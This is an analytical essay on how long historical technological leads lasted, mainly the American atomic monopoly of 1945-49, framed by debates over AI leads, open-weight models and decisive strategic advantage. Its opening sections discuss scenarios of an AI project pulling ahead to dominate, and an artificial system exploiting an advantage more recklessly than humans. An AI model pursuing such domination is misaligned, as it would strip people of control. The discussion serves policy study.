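# Short-lived technological leads in history, and whether trailing rivals constrained the leaders

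## What a technological lead is, and what it means to check one

A technological lead is a capability that one actor has and its rivals lack, or have in a much weaker form. The actor can be a state, an army, a firm or a laboratory. The actor with the lead is the leader, and a rival behind it is a follower. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a capability and the follower reaching it. Many leads in history lasted only a few years, and some gained the leader little even while they lasted, though others ended in the conquest of whole peoples.

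Both kinds of case now come up in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), especially about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on how to release such models, describes them as catching up with closed systems in only a few months. Some people hope that such a close follower can restrain the developer of the most capable model. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable strength, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Andy Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, appeals to democracy and open science, which he sees as sharing a distrust of concentrated power. Elon Musk expressed the same hope in 2015, saying that if everyone has AI powers, no small group can have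 an AI superpower.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) quotes Musk and agrees with him only in part. He thinks openness would make it less likely that one developer monopolises the benefits of AI, but he doubts that rival AI systems would restrain each other in ways that protect humanity. As a precedent, he notes that competition among many modern humans did little for the other hominid species that once shared the planet with them. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, compares superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to the atomic bomb. It argues that a country can fall behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles and make up for it elsewhere, but cannot do so if it falls behind in superintelligence. Experts and officials regularly draw the atomic comparison, according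 to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*.

Even the speed at which followers catch up can be used to support either side of the argument. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, an essay about a model from the AI company Anthropic, describes the history of AI as one of rapid diffusion. Diffusion is the spread of a technology to others through trade, copying, theft, publication or independent invention. The essay treats rapid diffusion as a danger, because once rivals and open models have the same offensive abilities, a smaller group can carry out a disruptive attack.

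### Three measures of a lead

The usual measure of a lead is time, or how far the rival lags behind the leader. Another is quality, or how much better the leader's version performs. A third is usable quantity, or how much of the technology the leader has, along with the trained people and supplies that make it work.

Suppose an island kingdom starts making a rifle that fires ten rounds a minute, when every other rifle fires three. Its mainland neighbour makes a first copy three years later, so the island's lead in time is three years. The copy fires nine rounds a minute, so the island now has almost no lead in quality. The island's one workshop makes 2,000 rifles a year, while the neighbour converts a large factory that makes 20,000. Two years after the first copy, the island is behind in quantity, with 10,000 of the new rifles to the neighbour's 40,000.

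The number of rifles mattered even before the copy appeared. At the end of its third year the island had 6,000 new rifles, which could fire 60,000 rounds a minute, while an army of 100,000 men with the old rifle could fire 300,000.

A claim that open-weight models trail by a few months is only about time. It leaves out how much better the newer model is at the task in question and how many copies each side can run. On the second point, Bostrom argues that if everybody has the same algorithms, or even the same source code, developers differ mainly in computation and data. Two laboratories could have identical models, and so no lag, while one had a hundred times as many chips to run them on.

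### Checking without catching up

A follower checks a leader by making it give up something it wanted, wait longer for it, or accept greater losses or expense to get it, and catches up by reaching the same capability. It can do either without the other. For example, a follower can make an occupation so difficult that a better-armed enemy withdraws, or it can copy the enemy's weapon perfectly but only a year after losing the war.

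Suppose the island wants a province on the mainland coast. The neighbour might deter it by threatening to march its large, old-fashioned army into another territory that the island values more. The army is then a counterweight, a strength of another kind that offsets the leader's technology. The neighbour might instead deny the island the benefit of conquest by flooding the province's mines, so that the island gains nothing worth having. Or it might make the conquest harder by ambushing supply columns for years. The island still has the better rifle in all three cases. The neighbour can also go after the advantage itself by copying the rifle or finding a countermeasure, perhaps deep trenches. A countermeasure is a device or practice that cancels a particular technical advantage without reproducing it.

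Deterrence works only if the leader believes the threat beforehand. Ambushes work slowly, and the follower may suffer far more from them than the leader does. Checking a leader therefore achieves less than defeating it, and the follower sometimes loses far more than it gains.

In *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (2017), Mark Brow, a United States Air Force officer, asks how long technological leads last. His question was prompted by rivals who had found ways to blunt the Pentagon's stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons, which led it to seek a new generation of technology. Strategists call the rivals' methods "anti-access/area denial" because they aim to keep an opponent's forces out of a region or make it hard for them to operate there. Brow writes that other powers usually have to match a lead or accept the new balance of power. He adds an exception from the political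 scientist Michael Horowitz, whose adoption-capacity theory holds that the money and organisation an innovation requires determine who adopts it. When an innovation requires a lot of either, rivals may look for another way to shift the balance.

Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier AI model in the billions of dollars. If Horowitz is right, a cost that high should lead many would-be imitators to check the leader in other ways. The few who can pay may still imitate the leader, as may those who can copy the result for much less.

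### Decisive strategic advantage

Some leads might be too large for any of this to work. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a superiority, in technology and in other respects, great enough to give its holder "complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). The definition specifies how much power the holder must have, but not for how long. The advantage needed also changes over time, since a technology able to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today, as the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because a dominant power might have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

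A powerful technology also does not automatically give anyone such an advantage. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, notes that AI systems could be worth more than the rest of humanity's joint efforts and still belong to many parties who do not act together.

One of two opposed views is that imitation erodes technological leads before they become dangerous. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for this view in a guest contribution to Grace's guide. He wrote that new technologies usually spread through the whole world or, in wartime, at most stay within one country or coalition. A small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the tool makes up for the group's size. The group also usually earns more by selling the tool than by hiding it. To outcompete the rest of the world, a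 team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times as productive.

A reader objected that the team would not need to beat the whole economy. Beating the armies of the northern hemisphere might be enough, and stealing might be quicker than producing. Christiano replied that a firm that grew so rich was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with robbing the world. Governments could check the firm this way without catching up technically, as long as they were still strong enough to seize its assets.

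The other expectation is that a leader can use its lead, or make it permanent, before imitators arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued for this from the history of the last three centuries. He used chess ratings, in which a 400-point gap gives the stronger player about a 90 per cent chance of winning, and claimed that the strongest state had several times been at least 400 points above the entire world of thirty years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships appeared. If the age of AI resembles the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, the equivalent of a thirty-year lead would be between three years and about four months. He argued that a laboratory could get that far ahead without out-inventing everyone else combined, because it could use all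 the public discoveries and keep its own secret.

He later conceded that the argument had wrongly treated a stock of secret ideas as the same thing as a lead in time. When a whole field speeds up, the same stock gives a shorter lead. A laboratory with 90 ideas that nobody else has is three years ahead of a field that produces 30 a year. If the field comes to produce 300 a year, those 90 ideas put the laboratory less than four months ahead, and it would need 900 to stay three years ahead.

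It is still unclear whether power over a rival depends more on how far ahead the leader's ideas are or on how many months the lead lasts. Comparing a state with the world of thirty years earlier cannot settle this, because no state has ever fought that world; its actual rivals had advanced too. Converting years into months also assumes that factories and training camps speed up as much as laboratories do. If they do not, a leader could end up like the island, with a superb rifle but only one workshop.

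The case for a permanent lead rests more heavily on increasing returns, where being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead. *AI-enabled coups* describes a project that pulls away from its rivals because its AI outperforms human experts at AI research. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, told 80,000 Hours that exponential growth preserves the ratios of power between rivals, while faster-than-exponential growth widens them. Forethought finds diffusion, the spread of technology to others, the most troublesome objection to this case. It tentatively concludes that the country leading in AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop others from copying. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the dominant view in Washington is that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence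 gains a durable and possibly permanent lead. The article calls for re-examining that view.

### Four questions for each case

Leads in technologies as different as bombs, ciphers and cotton mills can be compared by how long they lasted, whether the leader could turn them into force or wealth, what other strengths the follower had, and what the leader wanted.

How long a lead lasts depends partly on the rival. Brow compared early-warning radar, atomic weapons and stealth aircraft, and found that the radar lead was short and the stealth lead long. But he also insists on asking over whom a state holds its advantage, because a lead over a terrorist group or a poor country will outlast one over a near-equal. The United States designed stealth aircraft for use against the Soviet Union but flew them mainly against much weaker opponents, such as Iraq in 1991, which may partly explain why that lead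 lasted so long. A lead can sometimes be dated exactly. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates the American atomic monopoly from 16 July 1945 to 29 August 1949. The dates can also be hard to fix, since the first public use of a weapon shows every rival that it is possible and so helps to end the lead.

Having a device is not enough to benefit from it. Brow treats major military innovations as whole systems for applying force, in which the device is one part. The first radar designs were German, but Britain gained the advantage from radar in 1940. A firm faces the same problem when it has a better product but cannot make or sell enough of it.

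A comparison of the two sides' technology alone leaves out the follower's other resources, including its army, territory, allies and willingness to suffer. It also leaves out any sponsor, meaning an outside state that supplies the follower with arms, money, training or refuge.

The leader's aims are the hardest thing to establish. Forethought gives a commercial example. A country that wants to be as rich as possible will sell its new technology abroad, which helps others catch up and erodes its lead. A country that wants the largest share of the world economy might keep its lead, but it would have to refuse some of those sales and become poorer for a time. Values can also affect whether a country uses a military lead. A commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online discussion, guesses that the United States launched no first strike on the Soviet Union because killing millions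 of people outside self-defence was politically unacceptable, and concludes that what counts as a decisive advantage depends on the values of whoever holds it. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports that Bostrom has argued that many of the things that stop human beings from exploiting such an advantage would not apply to an artificial system. For example, most people will not stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an artificial system might.

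### Why the cases are not a fair sample

Counting the cases in which the follower held out would be misleading in more than one direction.

The written record overrepresents long resistance to better-armed invaders, which makes trailing rivals look stronger than they were. A ten-year war leaves memoirs, budgets and records of parliamentary disputes. A people defeated within weeks leaves historians little to study, because its own records may be lost and the victors have little reason to write about resistance that failed at once.

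In the discussion under Grace's guide, one reader cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each brought down an American empire with a few hundred Spaniards, and argued that two such conquests were no fluke. Others replied that epidemics had contributed greatly to both conquests and that large numbers of local people had joined the invaders. Two successes also mean little without a count of the similarly armed expeditions that failed, which are far less well known.

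When a leader holds back for its own reasons, it can also look as if a rival constrained it. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949. The Soviet army may have deterred it, or it may have been reluctant to attack anyway, and the four years of peace are consistent with both explanations. Telling them apart requires the leader's internal government papers, showing what it considered doing and why it decided against it, and governments tend to keep such papers closed for decades.

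Scholars narrow the sample further by choosing which cases to study. Brow took his three from the Second World War and after, when governments began to spend heavily on military science. All three technologies worked, and a great power backed each one. The lengths of those leads are some guide to how long one state can stay ahead of another. They are a much poorer guide for private companies, which hold the lead in AI and have to sell their technology to pay for the next round of research.

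## Why the American atomic monopoly gave limited power over the Soviet Union

During the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949, the Soviet Union rejected Washington's plan for international control of atomic energy, helped Communists take power in Czechoslovakia and cut the land routes to the Western garrisons in Berlin. The monopoly prevented none of this, though it may have made Soviet leaders more cautious.

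To make a rival obey, a country that has invented a new weapon still needs enough of the weapons, and the crews, aircraft and bases to deliver them. The threatened damage must be so great that the rival would rather obey than suffer it. The country must also be able to bear the rival's retaliation, and the rival must believe that the attack would come. The United States fell short on all of these to some degree, and in 1946 it had hardly any bombs.

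*Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) argues that a superior nuclear arsenal is of little use for compellence, which means making a rival do something or stop what it is already doing. The paper distinguishes this from deterrence, which means discouraging a rival from acting. But its cases begin with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and both sides had nuclear weapons in all of them, so the years before 1949 are a better test of what a monopoly can do.

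### Bombs, crews and aircraft

In *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, the political scientist Paul Avey gives these figures for the American stockpile at the end of each year. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.

| Year | Warheads | Total yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

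Air force planners had wanted far more bombs. *Stockpile, Storage, and Military Characteristics* (1945), a file from the Manhattan Engineer District, the project that built the bomb, records their calculation of September 1945. They estimated that destroying the fifteen most important Soviet cities would take 39 bombs. They added ten for enemy air bases in the Western Hemisphere and ten for cutting an army off from its supplies, for a total of 59. They expected to lose 35 per cent of the bombers and to miss with about a quarter of the remaining bombs, so only 48 per cent of the bombs they sent would hit their targets. They therefore needed to send 123 bombs to land 59. To destroy all 66 cities on their list, they wanted 466.

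The first joint war plan, in 1946, called for dropping 196 atomic bombs on twenty Soviet cities when the United States had nine. Phillip Meilinger, a retired air force pilot, explains in the Air & Space Forces Association's *The Early War Plans* (2012) that the planners had no reliable information about the stockpile and wrongly assumed it was large. At the success rate planners had assumed in 1945, nine bombs would have produced about four hits. They also thought it took three bombs to throw a large city into chaos, so the entire arsenal might have wrecked one city and damaged another.

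Assembly was slow too. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to put one bomb together in 1948, and in the middle of that year all the teams together could assemble only two a day. At that pace, the 50 bombs in stock at the end of 1948 would have taken 25 days to assemble.

Until 1948 the B-29 was the only aircraft that could carry an atomic bomb, and from 1946 to mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 B-29s were equipped to do so, all in a single unit at Roswell, New Mexico. A B-29 could fly about 2,000 miles out and return, so it could reach the main Soviet cities only from bases in Europe or Asia. The B-36, which began to enter service in June 1948, could fly over the Arctic from the United States, but at first the air force had few of them and little experience in using them. The air force also lacked escort fighters for the bombers and detailed information about targets.

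In late 1948, General Curtis LeMay took charge of Strategic Air Command, the force that would have dropped the bombs. He ordered a simulated attack, in which no crew hit its target. Half of the 303 bombing runs missed by more than 10,100 feet, which was too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to be effective, according to the historian Edward Kaplan, whom Avey quotes.

### The Soviet army as a counterweight

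Even an accurate bomber force would have left the Soviet army within reach of Western Europe. In March 1949, the British estimated that the Western powers could muster ten divisions and some smaller units against a Soviet attack. The Soviet Union had 30 to 35 divisions in Eastern Europe and another 135 to 140 at home. These counts exaggerate the difference, since American intelligence judged that a Soviet rifle division had half the combat power of an American infantry division. But even counted at half strength, the Soviet divisions in Eastern Europe were equivalent to at least fifteen divisions against the West's ten, before any reinforcements arrived from the Soviet Union.

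In November 1948 President Harry Truman approved NSC 20/4, a policy paper that estimated Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe and the Near East as far as Cairo in about six months. Avey accepts that some American estimates of Soviet strength were too high, but he does not think they were so far off that Western Europe could have been defended.

This threat to Western Europe gave Washington reason to be cautious, and not only for its allies' sake. American officials feared that if the Soviet Union captured Western Europe's factories, it could eventually threaten the United States itself. Europeans had more immediate reasons to worry. In a private letter, *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell (1948) predicted that a Soviet occupation would do damage that no later reconquest could undo. He also predicted that the first atomic bombs would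 have to fall on Western Europe, because Russia would be out of reach.

American war plans assumed that Western Europe would be lost for a time. Allied troops would retreat, perhaps holding on in Italy or Spain, while bombers attacked Soviet industry from Britain and the Middle East. The United States would then raise a large army and retake the lost territory. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, finds that in these years neither American nor Soviet planners thought the bomb could win a world war by itself. He also describes the bomb as America's counterweight to Soviet military power in Europe, which in turn offset the American monopoly.

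### The Harmon report

On 25 October 1948 the American secretary of defense asked what an atomic attack would do to the Soviet war effort, including the population's will to fight. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the question to six officers, two each from the army, navy and air force, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon. They reported in May 1949.

*Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, by Harmon, Rice and colleagues, examined the opening phase of Trojan, the war plan at the time. It called for attacks on seventy Soviet urban areas in about thirty days. The plan required 133 atomic bombs, including eight for Moscow and seven for Leningrad, according to the Air & Space Forces Association article.

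The committee estimated that the attack could kill up to 2.7 million of the 28 million people in the target cities and injure another four million. Soviet industrial capacity would fall by 30 to 40 per cent. The loss would not be permanent, though follow-up attacks could increase it. Oil refineries would suffer more than most industries, and aviation fuel would soon run critically short.

The committee concluded that none of this would by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously weaken its leaders' control over the people. For most of the population, the bombing would confirm what Soviet propaganda said about foreign powers and increase the will to fight. It would also do little to stop the Soviet army's first rapid advances into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. Lack of fuel and equipment would weaken the army only later, and how much later would depend on how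 much it had stored.

These estimates assumed that every bomb would reach its target area. The Joint Chiefs had told the committee not to consider whether the bombers would get through, which another group was studying. The committee also assumed that half the bombs would land within 3,000 feet of their aim points, but in LeMay's practice attack that distance had been more than three times as great. At the 48 per cent effectiveness that air planners expected in 1945, the 133 bombs would have produced about 64 effective strikes.

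The psychological findings were much less certain than the physical ones. The Joint Chiefs generally accepted the report but called its views on Soviet morale "informed opinions" about a controversial matter. The committee thought that only atomic bombs could quickly do serious damage to vital parts of the Soviet war machine, and it recommended preparing to deliver as many as possible early in a war. An early attack would make the rest of the war easier and save many Allied lives. But the war would still be long, so the bomb was a much weaker threat than a weapon that could make the Soviet Union collapse immediately.

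### The Berlin blockade

The blockade of Berlin was the most direct confrontation of the monopoly years. After the Second World War the victors had divided Germany into occupation zones and had also divided Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone. In June 1948 the United States, Britain and France agreed to form a West German state, and on 18 June they told the Soviet authorities that they would introduce a new currency in the western zones. The next day the Soviet Union suspended road traffic between those zones and Berlin. By 24 June it had cut the railways and waterways as well.

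The Soviet leader Joseph Stalin wanted to stop the creation of a West German state or drive the Western powers out of Berlin. In Avey's view, a simple theory of deterrence would have predicted that Stalin would wait for his own atomic bomb, which his scientists were already building. But he could not put off the German question until then. He feared that an industrial West Germany would join a bloc hostile to the Soviet Union, and he thought accepting that was worse than risking a confrontation.

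The United States responded with an airlift of supplies and a very faint atomic threat. In July Washington announced that it would send sixty B-29s to Britain. None of them could carry atomic bombs, and Soviet intelligence probably knew it. Holloway calls the deployment the most overt use of the bomb in support of American foreign policy in the period. Truman made no explicit atomic threat against the Soviet Union, and he did not formally approve a policy of being ready to use atomic weapons in war until September, almost three months into the blockade.

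Soviet forces applied much less pressure than they could have. They did not shoot down transport aircraft or jam the radars that guided them, and Soviet officials kept working with Western officials at the Berlin Air Safety Center, which managed the routes the airlift used. The Soviets also let food, coal and other goods into western Berlin from their zone. In October 1948 an American intelligence office judged that trade with the east still met the vast majority of the western sectors' needs. The Soviet army in Germany did not prepare for a wider war either.

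The airlift worked, and the creation of a West German state went ahead. In May 1949 Stalin lifted the blockade in return for a conference of foreign ministers, where the Soviet government acknowledged its duty to keep transport to Berlin running.

Avey argues that fear of atomic attack helped keep Stalin within these limits. Soviet leaders had already backed away from other confrontations. In August 1945 they gave up a plan to occupy part of northern Japan after Truman refused. In 1946 they withdrew from Iran under pressure and dropped their demand for a share in controlling the Turkish Straits. Stalin said publicly that atomic bombs could frighten only people with weak nerves, but he privately told his scientists that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet diplomat, recalled that the general staff worried about what the United States might do with as few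 as ten or fifteen bombs. On 30 June 1948, six days into the full blockade and before any B-29s reached Britain, the Soviet leadership approved new air defences, chiefly for Moscow.

This is good evidence of fear, but it does not show that fear decided what Stalin did over Berlin. Avey admits that there is little direct evidence of Soviet leaders weighing an atomic response when making decisions in the crisis. Few Soviet documents are available, so he relies heavily on American records and on historians who have used Russian sources. Some of his evidence comes from private talks with American diplomats, and Soviet officials had reasons to give them a particular impression. Stalin also had other reasons for caution. His country had just survived a German invasion at least as destructive as an atomic attack would have been in those years, and the United States could mobilise enormous industrial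 resources in a long war.

The bomb may also have made Stalin harder to bargain with. Holloway finds that it made Soviet leaders more restrained in using force but less willing to compromise, because they thought concessions would invite more pressure. At the London meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945, American negotiators hoped the bomb would make the Soviets more flexible, but the Soviets deliberately took a tough stand.

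### Preventive war and atomic ultimatums

Some people wanted the United States to do much more with its monopoly before it ended. One proposal was preventive war, an attack to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a danger later. Another was a Western ultimatum threatening war unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic energy.

Russell was the best-known supporter of an ultimatum. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) shows that his position depended on what he expected Moscow to do. In September 1945 he wrote privately that an American war against Russia within two years could save the world, but that he would not dream of advocating it. In December 1947 he publicly proposed an alliance that would threaten Russia with war if it refused to join, and said he thought Russia would agree. But in May 1948 he wrote to Walter Marseille that the Russians would not yield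 without war, and that war would be worthwhile even if it meant losing Western Europe.

Perkins considers that letter the only time Russell endorsed a threat he expected to fail. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* also defends him against the charge of wanting war, arguing that he meant the threat to prevent one. But Russell's hopes for peace depended on Soviet leaders giving in, and by 1948 he did not believe they would.

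Washington never issued an ultimatum, so nobody knows whether Stalin would have yielded to one. On the Harmon committee's figures, he had strong reasons to refuse, since his government would probably have survived the bombing and his army could have seized Western Europe in the meantime. But Stalin had not read the committee's report, and he may have feared the bomb more than American planners thought he should. In 1950 he worried that even a few bombs could destroy Moscow. Still, he had made a policy of not yielding to atomic pressure.

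American officers usually based their arguments for preventive war on pre-war theories of air power, according to Gentile's *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000). These theories held that no defence could stop every bomber, so the safest course was to destroy the enemy's bombers before they took off. Once the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, waiting for it to strike first might mean losing several cities. In 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll recommended changing the definition of aggression so that the United States could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs sent the board's report to the White House with the relevant paragraphs in brackets, because only the president could make so large a change.

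Truman did not launch a preventive war against the Soviet Union, and he wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing "except peace". In August 1950, Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. When General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview later that year, the air force chief of staff removed him from his post.

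Both men spoke after the first Soviet atomic test had ended the monopoly. In his study of American strategy from 1949 to 1954, the historian Marc Trachtenberg uses the phrase "wasting asset" for an advantage that loses value as the rival catches up. A country that expects to lose such an advantage has a reason to use it soon. The debate continued under President Dwight Eisenhower, whose planners in 1953 listed preventive war among the options for dealing with the Soviet Union. He replied that there were not enough bulldozers to clear the bodies from the streets.

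Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* later defended the case for acting early. It sets out the argument that a war with primitive atomic bombs in the 1940s could have prevented a far worse one in which both sides had hydrogen bombs. The central question in Blackwell's review of the book, *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, is why the United States did not use its monopoly to preserve it, either by threat or by war.

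Quester's argument depends on how likely the later war was. Suppose an early war would have killed ten million people and a later one 200 million. The early war would have saved lives on average only if the later one was more than 5 per cent likely, and only if the early war was sure to prevent it. The second condition is less likely to hold. The Harmon committee expected the Soviet government to survive the bombing and the industrial damage to be repairable. To stop Moscow from building a bomb afterwards, the United States would have needed inspectors or an occupying army inside the Soviet Union.

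### Could Washington have built bombs faster?

One could object that all these weaknesses came from a lack of effort, because a leader that wanted to dominate its rival would have built more than thirteen bombs by 1947.

The American stockpile may have been small partly because production was not urgent at first. In September 1945 the air planners noted that the United States had no approved programme for producing atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project that built the bomb, told them that their request for 123 to 466 bombs was excessive, partly because an attacker could make a city useless without destroying all of it. The planners expected better designs to replace the existing bomb and advised against relying on it too much. Production became more urgent as relations with Moscow worsened, and the stockpile grew from 13 bombs in 1947 to 170 two years later. This shows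 that faster growth eventually became possible, but not that the factories could have produced 170 bombs by 1947.

Even with 170 bombs ready, the air force would have had only about 35 aircraft able to carry them. If it lost 35 per cent of its remaining aircraft on every mission, as the 1945 planners feared for the first attacks, and replaced none, the fleet could have flown about 100 sorties. Crews would have dropped about 65 bombs, and about 49 of those would have landed close enough to their targets to count as hits. The assembly teams, at two bombs a day, would have needed 85 days to prepare all 170.

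A government set on domination would have bought bombers and trained crews as well. The American economy was several times the size of the Soviet one, so the United States could have afforded many more of both. The Harmon committee's estimates would not apply to an attack with enough aircraft and the 466 bombs on the 1945 list, since the committee itself said that a different number of bombs would require a new evaluation. Such an attack might have ended the Soviet Union as an industrial power. The American failure to dominate is therefore partly evidence of what Washington wanted, and a more ruthless government with the same four-year monopoly could probably have done much more.

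But more bombs would not have protected Western Europe or supplied the troops to occupy the Soviet Union. Washington also had less reason to hurry because it overestimated how long its monopoly would last. The Soviet test came several years earlier than the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had thought probable, and the strategists whom Russell consulted in 1947 and 1948 advised waiting because the West would be stronger in a few years.

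### Why the United States did not press its advantage

Secrecy about the number of American bombs is the least important explanation. It badly distorted the war plan of 1946, because the planners did not know how many bombs the country had. By 1949 planners had detailed lists of targets and a stockpile large enough to make those lists more realistic, but the Harmon committee still did not expect an air attack alone to bring victory. Soviet intelligence had a fairly accurate idea of the number of bombs, according to the historian Vojtech Mastny, whom Avey cites, so keeping it secret gave the United States little chance to bluff.

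War-weariness did more to limit American power. After years of depression and war, Western voters wanted an end to austerity, and governments found little support for large military budgets. The United States brought most of its army home from Europe. By 1948 it had the equivalent of two combat divisions in Germany, which were busy policing the country. Soviet ground forces were a serious counterweight partly because the West had withdrawn so many of its own. Winston Churchill had warned in 1945 that the British and American armies would soon melt away while Russia might keep two or three hundred divisions in service.

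Soviet military strength best explains why American war planners found war so unattractive, but it does not fully explain why Truman never tried an ultimatum. Gentile gives considerable weight to an American ideal of never striking the first blow, which made even supporters of preventive war cautious about what they said in public. That ideal did not rule out using the bomb once a war had begun, and Truman told his defense secretary that he would use it if he had to.

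The Korean War offers some evidence about why the United States held back when its enemy on the battlefield had no atomic bombs. In late 1950 Chinese troops drove back a force led by the United States, which by then had far more bombs than during the Berlin blockade. According to Holloway, Truman did not seriously consider using them and did not want to use so terrible a weapon again. His officials also had practical objections. They could find few good targets in Korea, their European allies strongly opposed the idea, and bombing Chinese cities might have started the larger war the United States was trying to avoid.

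## How the Soviet Union caught up, and when copying is slow

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. China started work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s, later stole American designs for one, and after twenty years still had an inferior aircraft. To copy a weapon, a country needs to know that it works, and it needs a design, the right materials, factories that can handle them and skilled people. Spies can supply the design and the knowledge that the weapon works. The country has to find or build everything else, and its worst shortage determines how long copying takes.

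### How the Soviet Union built its bomb

The Soviet Union had capable physicists well before it had a serious bomb project. In autumn 1940 Igor Kurchatov, later the project's scientific leader, reviewed the published research on nuclear fission and concluded that a bomb was possible. He thought it would cost about as much as the largest Soviet hydroelectric plant, an estimate Brow calls too low by several orders of magnitude. The government did not want to take money from its conventional forces, so it kept the research small.

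The Soviets also knew early on that other countries took the idea seriously. When Britain secretly decided in 1941 to begin research on a bomb, an informant in its civil service told them within days, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. But Stalin committed the country's resources only after Hiroshima showed that the bomb worked. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, he set up a special committee under Lavrentiy Beria, his secret police chief, and the small effort became a crash programme. Kurchatov had orders to build the bomb as quickly as possible, regardless of cost.

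Spies at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the United States designed its bombs, gave the Soviet Union much of the design. Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass all spied there during the war, according to *Oscar Seborer*, a Los Alamos history. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb* says Hall was 19 when he gave Moscow the secret of implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. The historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019. They were still waiting for government files that would show exactly what he had worked on, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

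Couriers carried information between the scientists and the Soviet intelligence officers, because American security officers were watching both groups and a direct meeting would have stood out. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog describes one courier, Harry Gold, as a chubby, inconspicuous man.

By most estimates, espionage saved the Soviet Union between one and two years. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission, gave that range for Fuchs alone, according to a newspaper report of the time, Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years for several spies together, while History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs* calls two years a conservative figure for Fuchs. These are informed guesses, because nobody can know how long the project would have taken without the spies. If they are right,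 the American monopoly would have lasted five or six years without espionage, instead of four.

Even with a stolen design, the Soviet Union had to obtain uranium and make plutonium from it in reactors. Soviet mines relied heavily on prisoners' labour, and Dean said in 1950 that the Soviet Union was rapidly exhausting its deposits in Czechoslovakia and Saxony. In 1946 the government set a target of around the start of 1948 for the first test, which took place twenty months late. After the test, the Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until 1 November 1949, or for a third until 28 December. This rate of about one bomb every two months suggests that plutonium limited the Soviet Union more than the design did.

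To build a bomb, the Soviet state had to create a new industry. Everything Everywhere's *The Soviet Atom Bomb* describes how Boris Vannikov's First Chief Directorate ran the mines, reactors and chemical plants, while Kurchatov and Yulii Khariton gathered leading scientists at a weapons institute in Sarov. The war had ruined much of the economy, but the state gave nuclear work priority for materials and transport. Brow uses an index of national strength that combines population, steel, energy and military resources. The Soviet Union had about 12 per cent of the world total on this index in 1946, while the United States had had 38 per cent at the end of the war. Stalin could concentrate what he had on one project, so he did not have to match American industry as a whole.

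### American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb

General Groves, who had directed the American project, expected the monopoly to last at least twenty years. As late as 1948 he wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union did not have enough precision industry, technical skill or scientists to come close to repeating the American achievement. Brow thinks Groves failed to understand how much Stalin was willing to spend. The CIA's estimate was closer, but weeks before the Soviet test it still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, according to MiGFlug.

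Espionage explains only part of the CIA's error. The Soviet Union tested a bomb almost four years before the agency expected it to, and spies probably sped up the Soviet program by one or two years.

### The nuclear balance after 1949

The first Soviet test ended the American monopoly but left the United States far ahead. In 1950 the United States had 369 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had a handful, according to Holloway. The United States could also use bases near Soviet territory, while the Soviet Union had none near the United States.

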